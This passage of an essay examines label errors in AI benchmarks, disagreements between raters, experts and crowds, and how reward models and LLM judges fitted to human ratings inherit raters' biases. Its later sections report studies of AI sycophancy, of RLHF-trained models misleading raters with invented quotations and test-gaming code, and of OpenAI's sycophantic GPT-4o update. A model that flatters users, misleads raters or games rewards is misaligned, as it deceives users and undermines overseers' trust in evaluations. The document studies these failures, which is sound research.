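Correcting such problems greatly raised the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, but the number of questions also fell from 202 to 116. Dropping 86 questions that a model always misses would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to 82%, so the smaller set could account for the whole increase. The reviewers also looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently missed on every attempt, so they wouldn't have found cases in which the model matched a wrong reference solution. Adjudicating only disputes creates the same bias.

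A benchmark on condensed matter theory gives cleaner evidence. Physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of those. With the same grader before and after the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Medical exams have similar problems. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys for 612 questions, mostly ones that divided the leading models or that all twelve tested models had missed. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key but still rejected it in 125 cases. Some keys were plainly wrong, while other questions were ambiguous or had outdated answers. Removing these questions raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the ranking.

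At least eight of the twelve models gave the same alternative answer to 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. The reviewers found a problem with the key or the question in 59 of these (63%). The audit relied on models, so it may have missed errors that they share.

Land and Bikel built a statistical test for finding wrong labels. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the label. On an ordinary hard question, stronger models should match the label more often. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% appeared to be wrong. But GPT-5.4 made that assessment by combining the judgments of several strong models, so a misconception common to strong models could look like a labeling error.

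The disagreements had several causes. Some labels came from mechanical rules that favored answers that met a formatting requirement, even when another answer served the user better. Other labels were errors copied from an older dataset. Some questions had two equally good answers.

Wrong labels can also raise the score of a model that has learned the benchmark instead of the task. One Skywork reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel identified as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. The Skywork model may have trained on some of the benchmark data or on data designed to improve benchmark scores.

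A label can be accurate but measure something other than what the judge is assessing. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an audit of benchmarks for alignment failures. In one test of sycophancy, the label recorded whether an answer was incorrect, not whether the model had moved toward the user's suggestion. An unrelated mistake would therefore count as sycophancy, and a judge that correctly said the answer wasn't sycophantic would appear to be wrong.

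### What an outcome leaves out

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. One *JudgeBench* problem asks how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. One answer gives the correct distance, 345 meters, after a flawed derivation, and the other gives 270 meters. JEV preferred the second answer and GPT-6 Astra the first. GPT-6 Astra's choice matches the label, but a student who wants to learn the method needs a better derivation than either answer offers.

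Li and colleagues checked whether confusion about this explained JEV's low score. They told JEV to give priority to the final answer and repeated the whole test, but its accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.4%. Most of its errors must therefore have had another cause.

Other outcomes arrive too late to help, because it may take years to learn whether an investment or a medical treatment was a good choice. Even then, sound advice can turn out badly. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and poor advice 50%. If we start out thinking the advice is equally likely to be good or poor, a good result raises the probability that it was good from 50% to only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 58%. Many similar cases would give stronger evidence, but we would still rarely see what would have happened under the alternative.

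### Separating the facts from the remaining judgment

A dispute about advice usually involves forecasts and preferences as well as claims that someone can check now. A finance question from Krumdick and colleagues is a simple place to start. Abigail leases telephones for her salesforce for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

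The standard allows a simplified treatment for low-value items, which spreads the total cost evenly over the lease. Abigail uses the telephones for nine months of 2023, so the expense is:

($21,000 / 2) × (9 / 12) = $7,875

She has paid only $3,000, so her accounts also show $4,875 still owed. Under this treatment, an answer that gives the expense as $3,000 is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of its style.

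Suppose Abigail could have bought the telephones for $18,500 instead of leasing them, using a bank loan at 7% a year. She asks two models which option was better. The first recommends leasing because it would leave her with more cash. Its answer also gives the 2023 expense as $3,000 and includes the claim that a bank loan would cost more than the lease. The second recommends buying and gets both facts right. A rater prefers the first answer, and the judge prefers the second.

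To compare the lease with the loan, we can treat the lease as a way of borrowing. It leaves Abigail with $15,500 more at the start, in return for two later payments of $9,000. The implied interest rate r solves:

15,500 = 9,000 / (1 + r) + 9,000 / (1 + r)²

The rate is about 10.6%, so the bank loan is cheaper. We can now list the claims that matter to the dispute.

| Claim | How to check it | Result |
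|---|---|---|
| The 2023 expense is $3,000 | Apply the accounting rule | False |
| The lease payments exceed the purchase price | Add the payments | True, by $2,500 |
| A bank loan would cost more than the lease | Compare the interest rates | False |
| The telephones will still be useful after two years | Look at how long similar ones last, or wait | Unknown |
| Being able to hand the telephones back is worth the extra cost | Ask Abigail | Depends on her |

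The third claim removes most of the conflict between saving money and keeping cash available, because Abigail could borrow from the bank and keep her cash at a lower cost. The remaining arguments for leasing concern how long the telephones will last and how much she values the option to return them.

A researcher could test how much of the dispute came from the factual errors by correcting both answers, changing their recommendations and tone as little as possible, and asking the rater and the judge to compare them again. If the rater now chose buying, the errors would probably explain the original preference. If the rater still chose leasing, the cause might be a forecast, a preference or a liking for the answer's style. Some people change their choice for no clear reason, so another group should compare the uncorrected answers twice to show how often that happens.

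Even after checking every fact, someone has to decide how much each error matters. *JudgeBench* puts correctness before style, so a correct answer always beats an incorrect one. That rule works for a question with one answer, but two pieces of advice may each contain dozens of claims, some of them false. Counting the false claims isn't enough, because some matter more than others. The false claim about the bank loan could lead Abigail to choose the more expensive option. The wrong accounting expense has little bearing on whether she should lease, though it would matter a great deal if she were preparing her accounts.

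## What counts as a mistake when the question is one of values?

A rater may make the same choice even after learning the correct facts. Abigail might still want to lease her telephones after learning that a bank loan is cheaper, and a rater might still prefer the answer that recommends leasing. To call that preference a mistake, we need some standard other than the facts about the lease.

Suppose a user canceled on a friend an hour before the friend's birthday dinner and asks two models whether to apologize. The first reply says the user did nothing wrong and a real friend would understand. The second says the friend had good reason to be hurt, and suggests apologizing and offering to pay for the empty seat. The user, acting as the rater, picks the first reply, and the judge picks the second. Whether the rater made a mistake depends on the standard used to compare the replies.

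| Standard | The rater is wrong if |
|---|---|
| True beliefs | The choice depends on a false belief, such as that the empty seat cost nothing |
| Instructions | The task was to pick the more useful advice, and the rater picked the more pleasant reply |
| Informed choice | The rater would switch after learning more |
| Expert opinion | Counselors prefer the second reply |
| Majority opinion | Most raters prefer the second reply |

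### False beliefs and misapplied instructions

A rater's choice is most clearly a mistake when it depends on a false belief, because the rater is then wrong by their own standards. Suppose the rater picked the approving reply only because they thought the empty seat cost nothing, when the restaurant had charged the friend $60. The rater would choose differently on learning this, and nobody else has to decide how much the friendship matters. But if the rater would have picked that reply anyway, the false belief doesn't make the choice a mistake.

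The false belief may be about the reply itself. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair." A rater who thinks so can check this by asking the friend to describe the same evening to the same model. If the friend also gets a reply saying they were entirely in the right, the model's approval was no evidence about who behaved well.

A rater can also misapply the instructions. If the task was to pick the reply that would better help the user decide what to do, a rater who picked the more pleasant one gave the wrong label. Their preference may still be sound, and the label would have been right if the instructions had asked which reply the user would rather receive. By this standard, a mistake is a label that doesn't follow the instructions, so whoever wrote the instructions decides what counts as one.

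The format of the task also affects raters' answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate pairs of replies in 720 conversations. The students scored each reply separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better reply in each pair. On 12% of the pairs, a student scored one reply higher but chose the other. The items on which students strongly disagreed also differed between the formats, overlapping by only about a quarter. Some of that difference must be chance, since only two students rated each item. Still, the reversals show that a single label is a weak guide to what a person values.

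### What the rater would choose with more information

Philosophers have developed the idea of informed choice into a theory of what is good for a person, known as a full-information account. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this process.

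In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you are now. In his example, a homesick traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

The approving reply may be like the glass of milk. If the rater knew how hurt the friend was and how the friendship would go after each reply, they might want their less informed self to read the candid reply. Railton's version of the test suits advice better than asking what fully informed people would choose for themselves, since they would need neither reply.

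Critics doubt that full information gives one definite answer. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that a fact can be represented vividly in many ways, which can lead to different desires. A photograph of the friend beside an empty chair might change the rater's mind when a sentence about the friend's disappointment would not.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned whether one person could have all the relevant information. Some of it is knowledge of what different lives are like from the inside. Someone who had lived all those lives might be unable to keep them in mind together, or might have changed so much that their preferences no longer represented the original person.

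An evaluation doesn't need full information, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections matter less here. A researcher can give the rater a few relevant facts and ask again. Velleman's objection still applies, because the researcher has to select and word the facts and could steer the rater in doing so. GPT-4's one-sided arguments may have steered raters this way in the MT-bench study. A fairer test would present the best case for each reply in plain language. As in the test of the leasing answers, a second group should choose twice without new information.

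If raters who receive the information switch much more often than the second group, many of the original choices were probably mistakes. A rater who sticks with the approving reply, perhaps because they had already decided to apologize and wanted comfort first, has made no mistake by this standard. Whether anyone can infer people's values from choices that may be mistaken is a separate question.

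### When experts and the crowd disagree about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings from crowd workers, three communication experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating questions, 21 in total. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in score more than small ones.

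| Comparison | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.58 |
| Experts with the model | 0.60 |
| Experts with the crowd | 0.33 |

The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but three others marked the response as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well.

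These results could mean that the crowd made mistakes or that it had a different idea of empathy. It may also have used the scale more generously. If two sets of ratings have the same spread, their weighted kappa is:

κ = 2r / (2 + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the ratings and d is the difference between their averages, in standard deviations. Suppose the crowd's ratings have a correlation of 0.58 with the experts' but are one standard deviation higher. Kappa is then 1.16 / 3 = 0.39, so this difference in averages alone could account for most of the drop from 0.58 to 0.33. The model had help with the scale because its prompt explained the researchers' framework and included three examples that experts had scored, while the crowd workers had at most brief training.

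The crowd probably made mistakes on some questions. One question was how much practical advice the supporter gave, which a reader can largely settle by looking for advice. On that question, the experts' kappas with each other ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, and the model's kappa with them was 0.74, but the crowd's was 0.34. Generous scoring might explain part of that gap more easily than a different idea of empathy could.

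On other questions, the experts may have been wrong. Several ask whether a response would make the person who shared the problem feel understood or cared for, and that person should know best. On six of the nine questions in one dataset, the ratings of people who had sought support were closer to the crowd's than to the experts' (median kappa 0.33, compared with 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the support seekers may both have inflated their ratings to be polite, which would make them look more alike. Comparing correlations would help check this, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation.

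The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. All three co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so they may share a particular theory of good support. The model also did not match them on everything. On whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, its kappa with the experts was 0.17, barely higher than the crowd's 0.12.

The experts' opinion therefore carries more weight on whether a supporter used a recognized technique than on how the response made someone feel. Similarly, a counselor may be able to predict how the friend will react if the user never apologizes, but the counselor's training doesn't determine how much the user should value comfort relative to the friendship.

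### Judges that fall short of experts

Judges don't always match experts as well as Gemini did. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to 25 requests in each field. The experts agreed with the judge's overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where guessing would give about 50%. Newer judges may do better.

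Szymanski and colleagues also asked about specific qualities, such as which answer discussed allergens more accurately and which was more encouraging. A false statement about an allergen is an error whoever notices it. But if a psychologist and a judge disagree about which answer is more encouraging, the client may be a better authority than either. An overall preference combines both kinds of judgment, so we can't tell from the two percentages how often the judge was wrong.

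In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested newer models on choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a question that divides experts. Ten researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and that researcher's preference is the gold label.

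The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, while other researchers' scores matched an estimated 77%. The other models matched as few as 41%, and nearly all were within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The models made some errors because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite the rubric's instruction not to. When both proposals answered the same question (18 pairs), hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. When the proposals answered different questions (74 pairs), Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels.

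The 77% measures how often experienced researchers agree with another researcher, though Baig and colleagues describe it as accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better and the researchers' errors are independent, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. Preferences that are common in the field would correlate their errors and make that estimate too high.

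The researchers also had just 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or about six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. Before discussion, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Research proposals can be judged against experimental results as well as experts' preferences. A judge could be good at predicting which experiments will succeed even if it is bad at predicting which proposals experts will like. Results are the better reference for whether an experiment would work, though they may not show whether it was worth doing.

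### Asking raters to check their own labels

VariErr NLI, a 2024 dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, separates errors from legitimate differences by letting annotators reject their own labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, without seeing who had written them, and marked which ones made sense. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected it and its reason in this review, and conflicting labels both count as legitimate if their annotators stood by them.

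In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data. Their statistical model implies that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. The implied rate is about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below average and 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above, but four annotators are too few to measure this variation well.

Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus. This is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were about a third lower on these items. Many of the labels that a majority vote would overturn were therefore ones the annotators still considered reasonable.

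Chew and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether annotators share one standard. They model the chance that one annotator accepts another's label and estimate how much it varies with four factors:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the reviewer is | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of reviewer and labeler | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

If the item matters most, the annotators probably share a standard and find some items hard, whereas they probably have different standards if the people and pairings matter most. Chew and colleagues conclude that different standards describe this dataset better, but the evidence is mixed because the item matters almost as much as the reviewer's strictness, and a strict reviewer may have the same standard as a lenient one but demand a clearer explanation.

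Some pairings also consist of annotators reviewing their own labels, so some of the variation between pairs could come from people favoring their own work. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even if some pairs do think alike, they may share a bad habit, such as judging by how many words the two sentences have in common.

Asking raters to judge the birthday replies again could help. A rater who chose the approving reply while upset might reject it two months later. But a rater who reliably enjoys approval would probably choose it again, so the check would miss a systematic error. The rater's written reason may be more useful, because it can show whether the rater was reporting a preference ("It made me feel better") or making a claim that someone can check ("it was objective").

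### Recording every acceptable label

Another approach is to ask raters for every rating they consider reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could reasonably give an item several ratings.

Suppose 100 users compare the birthday replies. Forty accept only the approving reply, 20 accept only the candid one, and 40 accept either. The last group might all pick the approving reply if they have to choose one, because it is more pleasant.

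| | Approving reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who choose it when they must pick one | 80 | 20 |
| Users who consider it acceptable | 80 | 60 |

A judge that picks the candid reply agrees with only 20% of the forced choices, although 60% of users find its choice acceptable. The approving reply is still more popular, but a developer who wants to screen out unacceptable replies would learn more from the second row. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by forced choices could yield one that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

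Recording every label a rater finds acceptable shows which disagreements come from having to choose just one, but it doesn't correct mistakes. A rater who believes that the empty seat cost nothing may still accept the wrong reply, and a careless rater may accept everything.

### Minority views and plain mistakes

Treating every departure from the majority as an error can erase minority views. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Consensus Trap*, which reviews 346 papers on data annotation. They cite evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men's ratings of street safety miss risks that women perceive. They also report that workers in insecure jobs sometimes give the labels they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. In that case, the majority label may not represent what most workers think.

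Suppose two of ten raters recognize a coded insult against their own group and the other eight don't. A majority vote marks the comment as acceptable. If this happens often, the method of Dawid and Skene gives the two raters even less weight, because it estimates each rater's reliability from how well their labels fit everyone else's. Yet the two raters know something about the comment's meaning that the other eight don't. Munir and colleagues defend such dissent as a legitimate perspective, but here the dissenting labels are also more accurate.

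The majority preference can also depend on who the raters are. Users who read advice about their own conflicts tend to prefer approval, while the disinterested raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. In MultiPref, another comparison dataset, experts and crowd workers prefer opposite answers on some items. A majority shows how common a preference is in a particular group, but a preference isn't mistaken just because it is unusual.

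However, treating every label as an expression of values leaves plain mistakes uncorrected. The researchers in the TASTE study were experts judging a partly subjective question, and they still made ordinary errors. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement, so the percentages for each cause are approximate.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
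|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| They had different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

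About a quarter of the disagreements arose because a researcher misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work. Keeping both labels as equally valid would preserve those mistakes. In about a fifth, the researchers had different priorities, and overruling one of them would replace that person's values with someone else's. Different predictions are harder to classify. Experiments may eventually show who was right, but until then both predictions can be reasonable.

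Anyone who overrules a rater on a question of values should therefore be able to name the rater's false belief, missed passage or misapplied instruction. Disagreement with experts or with most other raters is a good reason to look for such a mistake, and asking the rater to explain their choice is often the quickest way to find it. Suppose the rater of the birthday replies learns about the $60, sees that the model also took the friend's side, and still prefers the approving reply. If the task was to say which reply they would rather receive, their label is correct, even if every counselor would have chosen the other one.

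## Does fitting a judge to crowd ratings copy their mistakes?

Developers use human ratings to build judges as well as to test them. They can train a model's weights on the ratings, adjust its prompt until its verdicts match the ratings better, or try several ready-made judges and keep the one that agrees with the raters most often. Each method favors a judge that repeats the raters' systematic mistakes, because repeating them raises agreement. Whether the judge actually repeats them also depends on how many ratings the developers use, what information the judge is given and what it learned in earlier training.

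### Why agreement favors the majority's mistakes

As with the alternative annotator test, a judge agrees with raters most often when it predicts the majority's label, so copying a mistake raises its agreement wherever more than half of the raters are wrong. If 62% of raters pick the wrong answer on a certain kind of pair, a judge that also picks it agrees with a rater 62% of the time, while a judge that picks the right answer agrees only 38% of the time.

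A fitted judge can copy raters' mistakes only on items that it can tell apart from the rest. Suppose raters are right on 80% of ordinary pairs, but on only 40% of pairs in which the wrong answer cites an invented study. A judge that notices citations can learn to pick the right answer on ordinary pairs and the wrong answer on the others. A judge that overlooks citations has to treat all the pairs alike. If three-quarters of the pairs are ordinary, raters are right 70% of the time overall, so this second judge matches the ratings best by always picking the right answer, and it can end up more accurate than the judge that notices citations.

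Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

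Suppose correctness adds 1 to an answer's score and a confident tone adds 1.5. A hesitant right answer then scores 1 and a confident wrong one scores 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so a rater picks the wrong answer 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters picks it about 99% of the time.

The table applies these scores to 100 pairs that each contain one right answer. The fitted judge always picks the answer with the higher score.

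| Tone | Pairs | Raters right | Fitted judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both answers | 40 | 73% | 100% |
| Right answer more confident | 30 | 92% | 100% |
| Wrong answer more confident | 30 | 38% | 0% |

A single rater is right on about 68 of the 100 pairs, and the judge is right on 70. The judge is slightly more accurate because fitting it to the raters' choices averages out their random mistakes. It also picks the confident wrong answer every time, where the raters only tend to, but this loses less accuracy than the averaging gains.

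The judge agrees with raters on 76% of the pairs. A perfect judge would agree on only 68%, because it would disagree with raters whenever they were wrong. A developer who compared the two judges on 100 such pairs, with one rating per pair, would keep the flawed judge about 88% of the time.

Random errors in the ratings have little effect on this. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the share that favors the confident wrong answer falls from 62% to 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38% = 57%. The fitted difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 but stays positive, so the judge still picks the wrong answer. Removing careless raters would make the difference clearer without reversing it.

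The values of 1 and 1.5 are invented. Experiments have shown that a confident tone and flattery can each mislead raters, but they have not shown that either usually outweighs correctness. Each feature that Sharma and colleagues measured had only a small effect on raters' choices. Real crowds may be wrong more than half the time only on particular kinds of question.

### From biased ratings to a biased reward

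Flattery is one case in which researchers have worked out when a reward model inherits the raters' bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model to write answers that score well with a reward fitted to human ratings. For each pair of replies, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply:

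bias = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the average bias is positive, the fitted reward is higher on average for agreeing replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When the fit is imperfect, the result requires the bias to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

Because this is an average of log-odds, not of votes, agreeing replies can win most of the votes and still get a lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is very bad. Agreeing replies win 54% of all votes, but the average bias is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, so their average reward is slightly lower. The model would still score the agreeing reply higher in the other nine pairs.

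Shapira and colleagues then scored replies with public reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so the reward models had also learned a good deal about accuracy. Nobody rated these replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from raters and how much from gaps in the reward models' factual knowledge.

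Using such a reward to select answers can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose a model answers a hard question hesitantly but correctly 90% of the time, and confidently but wrongly the other 10%. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one that scores highest under the invented values above, the kept answer will be confident and wrong 81% of the time, because the 16 usually include at least one such answer. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern with real reward models. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic where it favored correction.

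They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies. A user who holds a misconception may prefer the reply that repeats it, whereas a separate rater may recognize the error.

### Answers that persuade their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how raters are affected when a model trains on a reward fitted to human judgment. The experiment used two tasks on which the researchers could check the answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

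Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a pilot study found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest official tests. In effect, this reward imitated the raters' incomplete checking. It predicted human ratings better than the full set of tests did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between two human raters was 0.63.

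They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Each reader had three minutes per answer, although reading an average passage of about 5,000 tokens in full would take roughly 15 minutes. Each student had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct decisions. The table shows how often they approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

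| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the reading model made up more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote while failing most of the official ones. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

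When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose far less. They tested this on 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, this reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on how well the model argued for it. Many of its arguments were unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. Weaker writing may therefore explain some of the difference.

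Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) have since seriously challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passages, and that the model in training received only the beginning of each one. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore make the model's answers more convincing but could hardly make them more accurate.

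Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference.

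According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention it and described its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would approve more of the wrong answers that remained after the repaired training. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, which could have affected the programming results, but they did not rerun that training.

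The repaired experiment is encouraging about crowd ratings, because a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could still teach another model to read more accurately, provided both saw the evidence. The original result is a better guide to cases in which nobody looks at the evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes one such case, in which readers can't tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is unless they check. That study still treats the work by Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result.

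### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' ratings seem to have made a model more sycophantic. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

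OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a follow-up quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. It still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

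According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations before the update's release missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off," but users who tried it in a comparison with the old version rated it well, and OpenAI released it. Users' approval had therefore shaped the model and then helped it pass the test, so if users reward flattery, a flattering model does well at both stages.

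This is the company's own account, and it does not establish how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. The users were also rating replies to their own messages, so the episode is weaker evidence about a judge fitted to crowd raters with no stake in the replies.

### Tuning a judge without retraining it

A developer can also fit a judge to its raters without changing the underlying model. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, did this with four small open-weight models that judged shopping chatbots' replies. Three people had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the target was their average score, rounded to a whole number.

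A model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers. The researchers used soft prompt tuning, which meant putting 32 extra lists before these and adjusting them to bring the model's scores closer to the human ones. They trained on 9,615 replies and tested on 1,941 others. Agreement rose for every model on all three qualities. For the smallest model's bias scores, Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.76 to 0.75.

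Much of this improvement came from correcting the judges' own mistakes. One of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B, had apparently applied the toxicity scale partly in reverse, since reversing its scores raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving the models the longer guidelines written for the human raters also improved their toxicity scores. A judge that misapplies the scale needs some form of fitting, and using human ratings is a practical way to do it.

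But the same process can teach the judge a human mistake. Suppose two raters overlook a veiled insult and rate the reply 5 for harmlessness, while a third notices it and gives a 2. The average is 4, so tuning pushes the judge to treat the insult as a minor slip. Janusko and colleagues call the target "annotation policy," meaning how these people rated. That term is more accurate than "truth."

The tuned numbers are also hard to inspect. Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the models, did as well with the numbers alone as it did with a written rubric added. Janusko and colleagues conclude that the numbers encode some mixture of information about the task, how the scale is used and the raters' habits, which their experiments can't separate. The toxicity prompts improved agreement on a different dataset, so they captured more than the quirks of one group of raters, though two groups can still share a mistake.

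In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method that is easier to inspect. They had 21 judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. Then they fitted a weight for each attribute so that the weighted total predicted a set of reference labels. The fitting changed only the weights, not the judges' comparisons. Average agreement with new labels from the same sources rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

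In the example with confident answers, this would be like keeping a judge's opinion of which answer is correct but raising the weight on tone to 1.5. The judge could then identify an answer as wrong and still prefer it. The priorities it learns depend on the labels. Longer answers tended to win in one of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used and to lose in another, so fitting a judge to each would push its preference about length in opposite directions. Some of the labels came from AI models or benchmark rules, so the 72% doesn't measure agreement with crowds alone.

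A judge tuned on only a few hundred labels may still learn such a preference from the raters. On three datasets, most of the gain from new weights came from the first 128–256 labels.

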